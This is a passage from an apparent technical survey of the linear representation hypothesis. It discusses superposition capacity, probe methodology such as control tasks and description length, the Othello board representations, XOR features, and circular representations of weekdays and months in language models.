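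Elhage and colleagues wrote that if a model did pack its features, researchers could still reverse-engineer the packing and unpacking like any other circuit. They expected serious trouble only if a model did complex computations without unpacking the features first, which they considered unlikely.

### How much room is at stake

A network that is short of dimensions might still gain from a code that is harder to read. The capacity theorems in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (February 2026) give a sense of how much. If at most $k$ of $m$ additively stored features are present at once, about $k \log(m/k)$ dimensions are enough for non-linear reading, as noted earlier. Linear reading of every possible combination, to within an error $\epsilon$, needs a number of dimensions $d$ between two bounds:

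$$\Omega_\epsilon\!\left(\frac{k^2}{\log k}\log\frac{m}{k}\right) \;\le\; d \;\le\; O\!\left(\frac{k^2 \log m}{\epsilon^2}\right).$$

The symbols $\Omega$ and $O$ leave out constant factors.

The upper bound comes from choosing directions at random. With enough dimensions, every pair of directions overlaps by less than $\epsilon/k$, so $k$ features together change a reading by less than $\epsilon$. The lower bound holds because, with too few dimensions, some feature's probe vector must overlap noticeably with the representation vectors of at least $2k$ other features. At least half of those overlaps have the same sign, so an input containing $k$ such features makes the error exceed $\epsilon$.

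Adding a bias and a ReLU to each linear reading lowers this requirement by at most a constant factor, because neither can change the order in which a linear function ranks the inputs. The ReLU in the two-feature example worked because the features rarely occurred together. A single neuron can't achieve the full reduction, because that requires considering the whole vector at once, for example by searching for the feature strengths with the smallest total that reproduce it.

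A guarantee for every combination is a strong requirement, though. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (September 2026) considers one fixed set of features at a time and allows a small chance of failure. About $k \log m$ dimensions are then enough for linear reading. An error below 0.5 is small enough to tell a feature at full strength from an absent one. For that error and a million features, the explicit constants in the proofs of the two linear results give the following numbers.

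| Features present at once | Linear reading, every combination | Linear reading, 99% chance of success, no noise | Non-linear reading, before an unknown constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22,100 | 1,530 | 115 |
| 20 | 88,400 | 3,060 | 216 |
| 100 | 2,210,000 | 15,300 | 921 |

The linear columns show how many dimensions are certainly enough, though a clever arrangement might need fewer. The last column shows only how the requirement grows, because the theorem doesn't give the constant. With 100 features present, the construction that works for every combination of features needs more dimensions than there are features, so a network would do better to give each feature its own axis. For a typical input, 4,096 dimensions are enough to read up to 26 active features out of a million. The table therefore doesn't show that large models are short of dimensions, unless they have many more than 26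 features active at once.

All these figures assume additive storage, so the saving in the last column comes from non-linear reading alone. Listing the features and their strengths would take $2k$ numbers, or 20 for ten features, which is smaller than $k \log(m/k)$ by only a logarithmic factor. A network that needs to save dimensions could therefore get most of the benefit by reading additive features non-linearly, while still storing them as directions. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* cites a proof that transformers can carry out this kind of step-by-step decoding, although that doesn't show that trained models do it. Packing makes more sense where dimensions are very scarce, as in small recurrent networks.

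Larger networks may run out of neurons before they run out of dimensions. Shi and colleagues report a result by Adler and Shavit (2024) on certain families of yes-or-no tasks. The number of dimensions needed to store the answers grows only logarithmically with the number of answers, but a network of width $m$ and fixed depth can compute at most about $m^2/\log m$ answers. If this also holds for language models, using extra neurons to save dimensions is a bad tradeoff.

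### How training produces linear structure

The argument that networks favour linear codes because they take fewer neurons to read is weakest where it assumes that training favours solutions with fewer neurons. Lee and colleagues call this explanation "largely speculative". Training reduces prediction error, and the usual objective doesn't penalise a solution for using more neurons. Using fewer could still help indirectly, because neurons that decode one concept aren't available for anything else.

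Reading a linear code takes little computation, but that also can't explain why some relations become linear and others don't. Lee and colleagues describe a study by Merullo and colleagues (2025), who looked for linear maps from a subject's activation vector in a middle layer to the matching object's activation vector in the last layer. The subject might be a country, for example, and the object its capital. Such maps tended to exist for pairs that often occur together in the training data, like countries and capitals, but not for rarer pairs, like companies and their CEOs. A linear code would be equally easy to read in both cases.

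In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) derive exactly how linear structure develops in a simple network whose inputs vary in shape (square or circle) and colour (red or blue). They subtract the average activation vector for red circles from that for red squares, do the same for the blue shapes, and take the cosine, $\alpha$, of the angle between the two differences. If $\alpha$ is 1, changing the shape moves the activations in the same direction for both colours, as additive encoding requires. If the network represents only the XOR of shape and colour, $\alpha$ is −1.

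The network has two layers of weights and no non-linearity. Let $\nu$ be the strength of the XOR pattern divided by the strength of shape itself, measured in the inputs ($\nu_x$) and in the targets that the network learns to predict ($\nu_y$). After long training, $\alpha$ settles at

$$\alpha_\infty = \frac{1 - \sqrt{\nu_x \nu_y}}{1 + \sqrt{\nu_x \nu_y}}.$$

Suppose the two patterns are equally strong in the inputs ($\nu_x = 1$) and XOR is weak in the targets ($\nu_y = 0.04$). With one hidden layer, $\alpha_\infty = 0.8/1.2 \approx 0.67$. With six, $\alpha_\infty$ is 0.88 in the last hidden layer, and as more layers are added it approaches 0.92, the value for the targets themselves. If the targets label shape and colour separately, $\nu_y = 0$ and $\alpha$ reaches 1 at any depth.

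In this account, linear structure comes from the data and the task, without assuming that training uses as few neurons as possible. It is also a matter of degree. Predicting the next word differs from labelling shape and colour separately, and Yang and colleagues note that $\nu_y$ may then be well above zero. If the starting weights are very small and the shape signal dominates, $\alpha$ climbs close to 1 during training and stays there for a long time before it falls to its final value, so a network may look permanently linear when it isn't.

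Non-linearities weaken the effect. Yang and colleagues proved that in very wide two-layer networks with leaky ReLU (a variant of ReLU) or an S-shaped activation function, the activation function never moves $\alpha$ further from zero. With ReLU, even perfect labels no longer guarantee $\alpha = 1$. Yang's team tested the idea on Google's open language model Gemma 4 E2B by removing the non-linearity from the MLP just before the final activations. The cosine rose for all 18 bilingual concepts they tried, such as English to Spanish, each with 80 word pairs. Linear probes generalised at least as well as before for 17 of the 18, but the average gain in accuracy was only about one percentage point.

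These results explain how training can separate two concepts that are mixed together in the inputs. They provide little evidence about packing, since a linear network can't produce a staircase and two concepts fit easily in its dimensions. A network with too few dimensions for its concepts might still learn a non-linear code.

### Proofs about the final layer

Some theoretical work seems to settle the matter by proving that language models represent concepts linearly. Park, Choe and Veitch, in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis in Language Models*, defined linear concepts through counterfactual pairs, such as "king" and "queen", which differ only in the concept. Lee and colleagues explain the derivation in the full version of that work. A model gives each possible next word $y$ a score, the dot product of the final activation vector $\mathrm{emb}(x)$ with an output vector $\mathrm{unemb}(y)$,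 and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. It follows that

$$\log \frac{P(\text{queen} \mid x)}{P(\text{king} \mid x)} = \mathrm{emb}(x)^\top \big(\mathrm{unemb}(\text{queen}) - \mathrm{unemb}(\text{king})\big).$$

If the final vector is (2, 1) and the output vectors are (1, 1) for "queen" and (0, 2) for "king", the difference between the output vectors is (1, −1) and the log-odds are 1, so "queen" is about 2.7 times as likely. In any model that ends this way, the log-odds are a linear function of the final activation vector, no matter how the earlier layers store information. Jiang and colleagues (2024) showed that softmax and the standard training loss also promote linear structure in that vector.

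Neither result extends to the middle layers, as Lee and colleagues point out. Another non-linear layer follows each middle layer, and the linear map that scores words comes much later. A model could encode a concept non-linearly in layer 10 and decode it in layer 20 without contradicting either theorem. Many concepts that researchers look for, such as truthfulness or political perspective, also don't correspond to a choice between two next words.

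Yet the evidence for linearity is strongest in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues cite a study of a 28-layer model in which probing and adding directions worked best at layer 15, for concepts including truthfulness, sycophancy and refusal. Studies of sentiment and political perspective also found the strongest effects in the middle layers. The non-linear representations in the survey appeared most often in the last layer, the only layer the proofs cover. This is consistent with the proofs, which guarantee linearity only for what determines the next word, because a concept like sentiment may be only weakly represented by that point.

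Lee and colleagues list the gap between theory and experiment as an open problem. The equations of Yang and colleagues don't close it, because under them $\alpha$ after training either rises or falls steadily from the first layer to the last and can't peak in between. The pattern fits better with the argument that networks favour linear codes because later layers can read them with little computation. Early layers may not have computed the concept yet, middle layers supply many later layers, and the last layer supplies only the output map. But this explanation was fitted to the pattern afterwards, so it needs an independent test.

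## What probes show, and how the choice of concept changes the answer

Researchers often test whether a concept is linear by training two probes on the same activation vectors, one linear and one a small MLP, and comparing their accuracy on new examples. If the researcher trained both probes properly and the MLP does much better, the activation vectors contain information about the concept that the linear functions training could find don't recover as well.

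When an MLP probe finds a concept that a linear probe misses, the network may store two simpler features linearly, and the MLP probe may combine them itself. The MLP probe's success therefore doesn't show that the network stores the concept non-linearly. It also doesn't show that later layers use the concept.

### How a probe can compute the concept itself

In the earlier two-bit layer, with activations $(A, B)$, no linear probe gets the XOR of $A$ and $B$ right in more than three of the four cases. Suppose we add a layer of ReLU neurons whose weights on $A$ and $B$ are each independently $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, which gives four possible kinds of neuron.

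| $A$ | $B$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(A+B)$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(A-B)$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(B-A)$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(-A-B)$ | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

XOR equals $\mathrm{ReLU}(A-B) + \mathrm{ReLU}(B-A)$. A layer of 20 random neurons has a 99.4% chance of containing at least one neuron of each kind, so a linear function of its output can almost always compute XOR, even though the layer is untrained.

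An MLP probe contains a layer like this, and training improves on the random weights, so the probe should find XOR in any network that stores $A$ and $B$, whether or not the network ever computes XOR. Linear probes can also mislead, because if the random layer is part of the network, a linear probe on its output will find XOR even though the network has learned nothing about XOR.

### The debate about probe complexity

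One response is to measure how much a probe can learn without help from the representation. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. They also gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "dog" might always count as a preposition, and trained the same probes on these tags. A probe can learn this control task only by memorising which word has which tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

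A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones. An MLP with 1,000 hidden neurons scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its 0.1-point advantage on the real tags is very poor evidence of non-linear information. With only 10 hidden neurons, the MLP's accuracy on random tags fell to 80.6%, while its accuracy on real tags barely changed.

The MLPs had a clearer advantage on a harder task, finding the word that each word in a sentence depends on grammatically. The best one scored 93.9%, against 89.0% for a bilinear probe, which is linear in each word's vector separately. Hewitt and Liang concluded that a bilinear function can't extract some of ELMo's information about syntax. But when they chose the settings with selectivity in mind, the gap shrank from 4.9 points to 1.8, which means that much of the original gap came from how they set up the probes.

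Selectivity measures memorisation, but a probe can compute a concept without memorising anything. A probe with only two hidden neurons can compute XOR. It can't memorise many random tags, so it would look highly selective even though it was computing XOR itself. Accuracy on random tags also depends partly on how easily a word can be identified from its representation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that replaces the separate classifier with a prompt. The method reached 74.48% accuracy on random tags and was the least selective in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

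Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the preference for simple probes altogether. They argued that probing should estimate the mutual information between the tag $T$ and the representation $R$,

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R),$$

where $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the tag beforehand and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty left after seeing the vector. A probe's prediction error, measured in bits, can't on average be lower than $H(T \mid R)$. Every probe therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and the most accurate probe gives the best one. On this view there is no difference between finding a concept in the representation and learning to compute it.

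They also concluded from their definition that the vectors contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence does. Two different sentences almost never produce identical vectors, so a probe could in principle recover the whole sentence. A perfect probe would therefore reveal facts about the language but nothing about the network.

Mutual information also can't show whether a code is linear. If $A$ and $B$ are independent coin tosses, the two-bit layer contains one full bit of information about XOR, as much as a layer that stores XOR on its own axis. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledged that many researchers want to know how easy information is to extract, and urged the field to define this, but offered no definition. Their experiments showed why one was needed. In theory, the vectors of BERT, a language model that takes context into account, contain at least as much information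 about a word's part of speech as vectors that ignore context. Yet their probes extracted more from BERT in only five of eleven languages.

The two camps differ less in practice than in argument. Pimentel and colleagues proposed their own baseline, which degrades the representation and keeps the real labels. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that this is equivalent to randomising the labels, as long as the degrading is also random.

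Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, came closer to a definition of ease. Imagine that Alice has the activation vectors and their labels, while Bob has only the vectors. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels uncompressed. Both then train the same probe on those labels, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. With $K$ possible labels, $S$ blocks and $n_1$ labels in the first block, the total length in bits is

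$$L = n_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{b=2}^{S} \; \sum_{j \in \text{block } b} \log_2 \frac{1}{p_{b-1}(y_j \mid x_j)},$$

where $x_j$ is an activation vector, $y_j$ is its label, and $p_{b-1}$ is the probe trained on all the blocks before block $b$. The total is small if the probe predicts well after seeing only a few examples.

In ELMo's lowest layer, an MLP probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%). But the description length, which is the number of bits needed to send the tags, was 173 kilobits for the real tags and 302 for the random ones. Across ten probe settings, accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly in eight, while description length ranked them correctly in all ten. Description length also separated trained networks from untrained ones more sharply. For labelling phrases, accuracy was 86% with the trained network and 78% with random weights, but the untrained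 network needed nearly twice as many bits.

But a short description length, like high selectivity, doesn't show that the network had already combined two features, because an MLP probe can learn the XOR of two prominent features from few examples. Description length also measures how hard it is for one kind of probe to learn a concept from scratch, which may differ from how hard it is for a later layer to extract it.

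### A non-linear probe with no extra parameters

White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, tried to avoid the problem by comparing two probes of equal size. The linear probe, from earlier work by Hewitt and Manning, learns a matrix $B$ so that the distance $d = \|Bh_i - Bh_j\|$ between two words' vectors matches the number of steps between the words in the sentence's syntactic tree. White and colleagues replaced $d$ with

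$$d' = \sqrt{2 - 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{d^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)},$$

which adds no parameters. They applied both probes to BERT in six languages and used the predicted distances to rebuild the trees. The new probe recovered more of the links in every language, rising from 58.0% to 62.8% in English and from 48.5% to 57.0% in Tamil. They concluded that BERT encodes at least part of its syntactic knowledge non-linearly.

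That conclusion has a problem. Since $d'$ always rises with $d$, the new formula never changes which of two pairs of words is closer. With $\sigma = 1$, distances of 1, 2 and 3 become 0.89, 1.32 and 1.41. The procedure that rebuilds the tree uses only the order of the distances, so the matrix $B$ that the non-linear probe learned would give exactly the same trees with the ordinary distance.

The formula therefore helped by leading training to a better $B$. Because $d'$ can't exceed 1.42, training gains little from pairs that are already far apart and concentrates on close ones, which matter most for the links. White and colleagues suggest this is why the probe did worse on another measure, the rank correlation with the true distances, which fell in English, Finnish and Korean. Their result shows that two probes with the same number of parameters can differ in how well their training suits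 the task. It isn't evidence that a linear map can't recover the syntax.

### The Othello board

The best-known reversal in this debate concerns a network trained on Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip each other's discs by trapping them. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) tested whether a transformer given only lists of moves, such as E3 or F4, would keep track of the board. They trained an eight-layer model on 20 million games of random legal moves, and it learned to predict a legal next move with an error rate of 0.01%.

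Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were only slightly more accurate on the trained network than on one with random weights. MLP probes reached 98.3% accuracy on the trained network, against at most 74.6% on the random one, so their accuracy clearly depended in part on what the network had learned. They concluded that the representation "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way".

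They also tested whether the network uses its representation of the board to predict moves. They adjusted the activation vectors by gradient descent until the MLP probe classified a chosen square as flipped, and repeated this in each of the later layers. Then they compared the network's top predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. Across 1,000 cases, the average number of wrong or missing moves was 0.12, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. For boards that no legal game could produce, the average was 0.06 with the intervention and 2.59 without it.

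In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used the same network but relabelled each square as "mine", "yours" or empty, from the point of view of the player about to move. Linear probes then reached 99.6% accuracy.

| Accuracy across layers | Li and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, black/white/empty | 76.9–79.6% | 62.2–75.0% |
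| MLP probe, black/white/empty | 88.7–98.3% | 63.4–98.7% |
| Linear probe, mine/yours/empty | not tested | 90.9–99.6% |
| Linear probe, untrained network | 71.1–73.3% | 33.9–37.0% |

The survey by Lee and colleagues summarizes the contrast as 62–75% against 99%. These figures match the paper by Nanda and colleagues, but the 62% makes the contrast look larger than it was. It comes from the earliest point in the network, where even the MLP probe scored only 63%. Everywhere else, the linear probes for black and white scored 74–75%, and Li and colleagues' own scored 77–80%. Li and colleagues' baseline is also more trustworthy than the 34–37% in the other column, which a probe that always answered "empty" would beat because about 53% of squares are empty.

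The two-bit example explains these numbers. Black moves on odd turns and white on even ones. A disc is black if it is mine and black is to move, or if it is yours and white is to move. Its colour is therefore an XOR-like combination of "mine" and whose turn it is. If the network stores both linearly, no linear probe can recover the colour, but an MLP probe easily can. A linear probe could still identify the empty squares. If it did so perfectly and guessed each disc's colour, it would score about $53 + 47/2 \approx 76\%$, close to what both papers found.

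Nanda and colleagues also intervened by adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activation vector at each layer to flip a square. The average error was 0.10, slightly lower than the 0.12 from gradient descent. When they added the "empty" direction to erase a disc, the average error was 0.02, compared with 0.11 for the non-linear method and 2.73 with no intervention.

The original non-linear intervention succeeded even though a linear description was also available. Its success showed that the network uses the board, but gave little evidence about the form in which the network stores it. Likewise, when interventions use learned non-linear maps, more powerful maps give weaker evidence about how the network stores information.

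Nanda and colleagues also found support for the new labels outside the probes, in attention heads that attend only to the current player's moves and others that attend only to the opponent's. Such heads would have no obvious use in a network that worked with black and white. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also found the relabelled board with linear probes, even in a single-layer network. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on the game, including Mistral and Qwen2.5, and reported up to 99% accuracy at matching moves to board positions without supervision. This is evidence that larger models also learn the board, but it doesn't show that they store it linearly.

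### XORs that linear probes can read

In Othello, a linear probe failed on an XOR of two stored features. Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, however, reported that linear probes could read the XOR of two features in large language models, even when the features were unrelated, such as whether a text mentions a banana and whether it contains the word "true".

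This is surprising because a network that stores $A$ and $B$ as directions doesn't automatically have a direction for their XOR. A linear probe with a threshold can already detect "both" and "either" from those two directions, but not "exactly one". The network has to add a further direction for that, and most of these combinations have no obvious use to a model. A probe that detects "either" gets three of the four cases right, so only an accuracy clearly above 75% on balanced data is evidence of the extra direction.

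One proposed explanation is that a model may learn to compute many XORs at once because they are useful collectively, even if it doesn't need any particular one. If a layer stores $A$, $B$ and their XOR along separate directions, the next layer can compute any yes-or-no function of $A$ and $B$ with a single linear map. This leaves open why the model computes XORs of pairs but not XORs of XORs.

Others in the discussion under *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* thought the XORs were a by-product. If neurons help compute several features at once, the output for $A$ will depend a little on whether $B$ is present. One commenter found that XORs could be read from random MLPs, much as in the coin-toss example.

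Nor does the model have to compute XOR itself. Since

$$A \oplus B = A + B - 2(A \wedge B),$$

where $\oplus$ means "exactly one" and $\wedge$ means "both", a trace of "both" along any new direction makes XOR linearly readable. A neuron that fires a little more strongly when two features coincide would do.

The by-product explanation seems more likely, because it doesn't require the XORs to be useful to the model and because untrained layers show the same effect. If it is correct, success with a linear probe, like success with a non-linear one, is weak evidence that a network has learned a concept.

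The finding also matters for anyone who relies on linear probes. Suppose a developer trains a probe for "this statement is true" on English text only. The feature "this text is in French" is always 0 in the training data, so "true" and "true XOR French" have identical labels, and the probe may learn a mixture of the two directions. On French text, "true XOR French" is the opposite of "true", so the probe could get worse or even give the wrong answer. One reply is that models devote more of their activations' variance to basic features than to derived ones, so training will mostly pick the right direction, which would reduce the problem but not remove it.

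*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) shows that with enough random non-linear features, a linear probe can recover almost any smooth property of the input. The paper's simulation passed a point in a square through fixed random waves and then an MLP. Once the MLP was about 100 neurons wide, a linear probe could recover the point's coordinates almost perfectly, whether or not the network had been trained.

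One proposed test also predicts the activation vector from the concept and measures the share of the vector's variance that the concept explains linearly. At a width of 1,024, this reverse score was 0.99 for a network trained with a penalty on large weights, 0.78 for one trained without it, and about 0.2 for a random network. Six pretrained vision models scored between the extremes, with more structure than a random network but far from a linear code for the properties tested.

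A perfectly linear feature can still have a low reverse score. In a layer that stores 100 independent features at equal strength, each on its own axis, each feature explains only 1% of the variance. Kutluozen and colleagues correct for this by comparing the score with the highest possible score for a concept with the same number of dimensions. Even after this correction, a feature that is weaker than its neighbours scores low, as does a concept that lies on a curve. The test shows whether a concept dominates the representation, which is a stronger requirement than any of the four meanings of "linear" set out earlier.

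### Maps and dates

An early comparison of linear and MLP probes on a large language model found almost no difference in how well they performed. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) gave the Llama-2 models the names of places, people and artworks, as well as news headlines, and trained probes to predict latitude and longitude, or a date, from the activation vector at the last token of each name or headline. The scores below are for the largest model and give $R^2$, the share of the variation that a probe explains on new examples.

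| Probe | World | USA | New York City | Historical figures | Artworks | Headlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.911 | 0.864 | 0.359 | 0.835 | 0.885 | 0.746 |
| MLP, 256 neurons | 0.926 | 0.869 | 0.312 | 0.839 | 0.884 | 0.739 |

Across three model sizes and six datasets, the MLP probe scored higher than the linear probe in 9 of 18 comparisons, never by more than 0.02. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as strong evidence that the models represent space and time linearly, "or at the very least" that both are linearly decodable.

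The more cautious wording is better. An MLP can reproduce any linear function, so when it scores lower than a linear probe, as it did by almost 0.1 on headlines in the smallest model, it has overfitted or trained badly. The comparison may therefore understate what a good non-linear probe would find. A linear probe, like an MLP, can also assemble a concept from other features. If a model has a separate direction for each country, a probe can predict latitude by weighting each direction by the latitude of that country's centre, even though the model has no map of the world.

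Gurnee and Tegmark tested for this by leaving whole countries out of the probe's training data. They measured the error for a place such as Paris as the share of places whose predicted locations were closer to the real Paris than Paris's own predicted location was. Random guesses average 0.5. For the largest model, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when countries were left out. When boroughs of New York City were left out, it rose from 0.262 to 0.433, close to guessing. The probes tended to put a missing country in the right direction from its neighbours but in the wrong place. This is evidence against the model representing only country labels, though Gurnee and Tegmark called it weak evidence and noted that a hierarchy of regions could produce the same pattern.

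### A checklist for claims of non-linearity

Someone who reports that an MLP probe beats a linear one and concludes that the network stores the concept non-linearly should be able to show the following.

1. The probes have suitable controls. Tune the linear probe as carefully as the MLP, try MLPs with very few hidden neurons, and compare description lengths as well as accuracy. The control labels should match the shortcut that a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) gives a good example from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Its probes predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's chain of thought into another run will succeed. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One of its controls therefore shuffles the labels only among states at the same position, and all 50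 probes at the layers it studied beat that control.

2. The advantage is much larger in the trained network than in an untrained one with the same architecture. The Othello network passed this test easily, because the MLP's lead over the linear probe was only a point or two with random weights and about 20 points in the later layers after training.

3. No reasonable relabelling removes the advantage. List the simpler features that could combine to give the concept, and probe for each of them. It also helps to train separate linear probes on subsets of the data, because an XOR becomes linear when one of its parts is fixed. In Othello, a linear probe trained only on positions with black to move should find the black discs, since all of them are "mine". With white to move, the same direction should give the opposite answer. The claim by Li and colleagues had passed the first two tests in all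 but name, and it failed here.

4. The advantage survives on new kinds of data. Hold out whole countries, topics or combinations of features, because a random split leaves near-copies of the test examples in the training data.

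## Features with several dimensions and features on curves

Relabelling the Othello board turned a feature that looked non-linear into a set of linear ones. Relabelling can't do this for a feature that needs two or more directions and can't be split into simpler parts. The best-known examples are the circles that Engels and colleagues found for the days of the week and the months of the year. These circles are good evidence that some features have several dimensions, though researchers still disagree about whether to call such features non-linear.

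### When a feature doesn't split

Any two one-dimensional features look like a two-dimensional one if a researcher plots them together, so Engels and colleagues needed a rule to exclude such pairs. They define a feature as a function that assigns a point in a space of one or more dimensions to every input on which the feature is active. The feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of that space divides its coordinates into two parts, $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$, that meet at least one of two conditions:

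- The parts are statistically independent, so $p(\mathbf{a}, \mathbf{b}) = p(\mathbf{a})\,p(\mathbf{b})$. Such a feature is separable. Their example is the latitude and longitude of places.
- The inputs fall into two groups that don't overlap, and $\mathbf{b}$ is zero throughout one of them: $p(\mathbf{a}, \mathbf{b}) = w\,p_1(\mathbf{a})\,\delta(\mathbf{b}) + (1-w)\,p_2(\mathbf{a}, \mathbf{b})$. Such a feature is a mixture. An example is the breed of a dog, if each breed has its own direction and no dog has two breeds.

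A feature that meets neither condition is irreducible. Real data never fit these conditions exactly, so two indices measure how close a feature comes to each. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the feature's two parts over all rotations. For a two-dimensional feature, the mixture index is the largest share of points that lies within a narrow band around a straight line.

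Suppose the seven weekdays are equally common and evenly spaced on a circle. Even in the rotation that makes the two coordinates least dependent, one coordinate provides 1.95 bits of information about the other, whereas independent coordinates would provide none. A band around the line through two days contains 2/7 of the points, or 29%, and no band of the width used in the paper contains three days. If times between the days filled the circle evenly, the largest share of points in any such band would fall to about 22%. A weekday circle is therefore far from separable, but how far it is from a mixture depends partly on whether there are points between the days.

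### Finding the circles

Engels and colleagues searched for irreducible features with sparse autoencoders. The sparsity penalty tends to make an autoencoder cover a circle with many entries that point in slightly different directions, so the researchers grouped entries with similar directions. They then rebuilt the activation vectors from one group at a time and applied the two indices to the resulting points. Among 1,000 groups from GPT-2, the groups for weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th, respectively. Mistral 7B also had circles for weekdays and months.

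The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components (the directions along which the points vary most, in order). The circle's radius varied with the first component, which measured intensity, so the whole shape resembled a cone. This fits the condition in Anthropic's notes that scaling a feature should change only its intensity. The researchers found few other interpretable shapes and didn't know whether such shapes are rare or their method missed them.

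Text statistics may explain why the circles exist. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues observed in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) that how often two months appear together depends only on the interval between them. In a 12-by-12 table of these frequencies, each row is the previous row shifted by one place. The main patterns in such a table are always waves, $\cos(2\pi k m/12)$ and $\sin(2\pi k m/12)$ for month $m$ and a whole number $k$. The slowest pair, $k = 1$, puts the months on a circle, and faster waves bend that circle out of its plane.

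Karkada and colleagues proved that word-embedding models learn this geometry and found that it matches the shapes in large language models. The shape persisted when they removed every sentence that mentioned two months together. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the proof to other symmetries, including those of musical chords, for which it predicts the circle of fifths. A circle can therefore appear because of regularities in the text, whether or not the network computes anything with it.

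### Testing whether models use them

To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 weekday questions and 143 of 144 month questions correctly. Mistral 7B got 31 and 125 right, and GPT-2 got only 8 and 10, although it also has the circles.

They fitted a linear map from the first five principal components at the weekday's token to the point $(\cos(2\pi\alpha/7), \sin(2\pi\alpha/7))$, where $\alpha$ is the day's number. Then they moved the activation vector to the point for another day and replaced everything outside the plane with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as copying in the whole activation vector from a prompt about the other day.

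The plane that the sparse autoencoder found worked nearly as well as one fitted directly to the task. At layer 8 of Mistral 7B, it changed the average gap between the old and new answers' logits (their scores before softmax) to −2.01, compared with −2.58 for the fitted plane. More negative numbers mean a stronger shift to the new answer. At layer 6, the autoencoder's plane still gave −2.32, while the plane fitted at layer 8 had no effect (0.03). In another test, the activation vector was moved to points inside and outside the circle, and Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle.

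These interventions show that the plane contains enough information for the task. Because they averaged away everything outside the plane, they are weaker evidence about how much the model relies on it in an ordinary run. They also don't show that the model adds days by rotating the circle. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts. If so, the model might read the day from a circle, do ordinary arithmetic and convert the result back.

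The first version of the work by Engels and colleagues was called *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*. The debate over whether several dimensions make a feature non-linear led them to add "one-dimensionally" to the title, which narrows it to the claim that the experiments support. Their revised hypothesis keeps addition, writing the activation vector as

$$\mathbf{x}(t) = \sum_i \mathbf{V}_i\,\mathbf{f}_i(t),$$

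where $\mathbf{f}_i(t)$ is the value of an irreducible feature for input $t$, and the matrix $\mathbf{V}_i$ places it in a small subspace nearly at right angles to the others.

### Is a circle non-linear?

Suppose a network puts Monday at (1, 0) and each following day 51.4 degrees further around the unit circle. The table lists each day's coordinates $(x, y)$ and the best linear estimate of the day's number from them, $3 - x - 2.08y$.

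| Day | Number | Coordinates | Best linear estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0 | (1.00, 0.00) | 2.00 |
| Tuesday | 1 | (0.62, 0.78) | 0.75 |
| Wednesday | 2 | (−0.22, 0.97) | 1.20 |
| Thursday | 3 | (−0.90, 0.43) | 3.00 |
| Friday | 4 | (−0.90, −0.43) | 4.80 |
| Saturday | 5 | (−0.22, −0.97) | 5.25 |
| Sunday | 6 | (0.62, −0.78) | 4.00 |

The estimate puts Monday between Wednesday and Thursday, and Sunday between Thursday and Friday, so the day isn't simply encoded linearly with noise, even though the estimate explains 66% of the variance. As with the hour on a clock, the angle isn't a linear function of the activation vector.

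Someone who considers the circle linear can reply that the problem is the numbering, which jumps from 6 to 0 between Sunday and Monday although those days are as close as any other neighbours. The circle's coordinates have no such jump. Changing Monday to Tuesday also adds the same vector, (−0.38, 0.78), whatever else the sentence mentions.

But no single vector turns every day into the next. Changing Monday to Tuesday adds (−0.38, 0.78), while changing Tuesday to Wednesday adds (−0.85, 0.19), which points in a quite different direction. In word arithmetic, by contrast, one vector turns both "king" into "queen" and "man" into "woman". Bhalla and colleagues treat curves as outside the scope of the hypothesis for a similar reason, since curves encode meaning in the distances between points as well as in directions.

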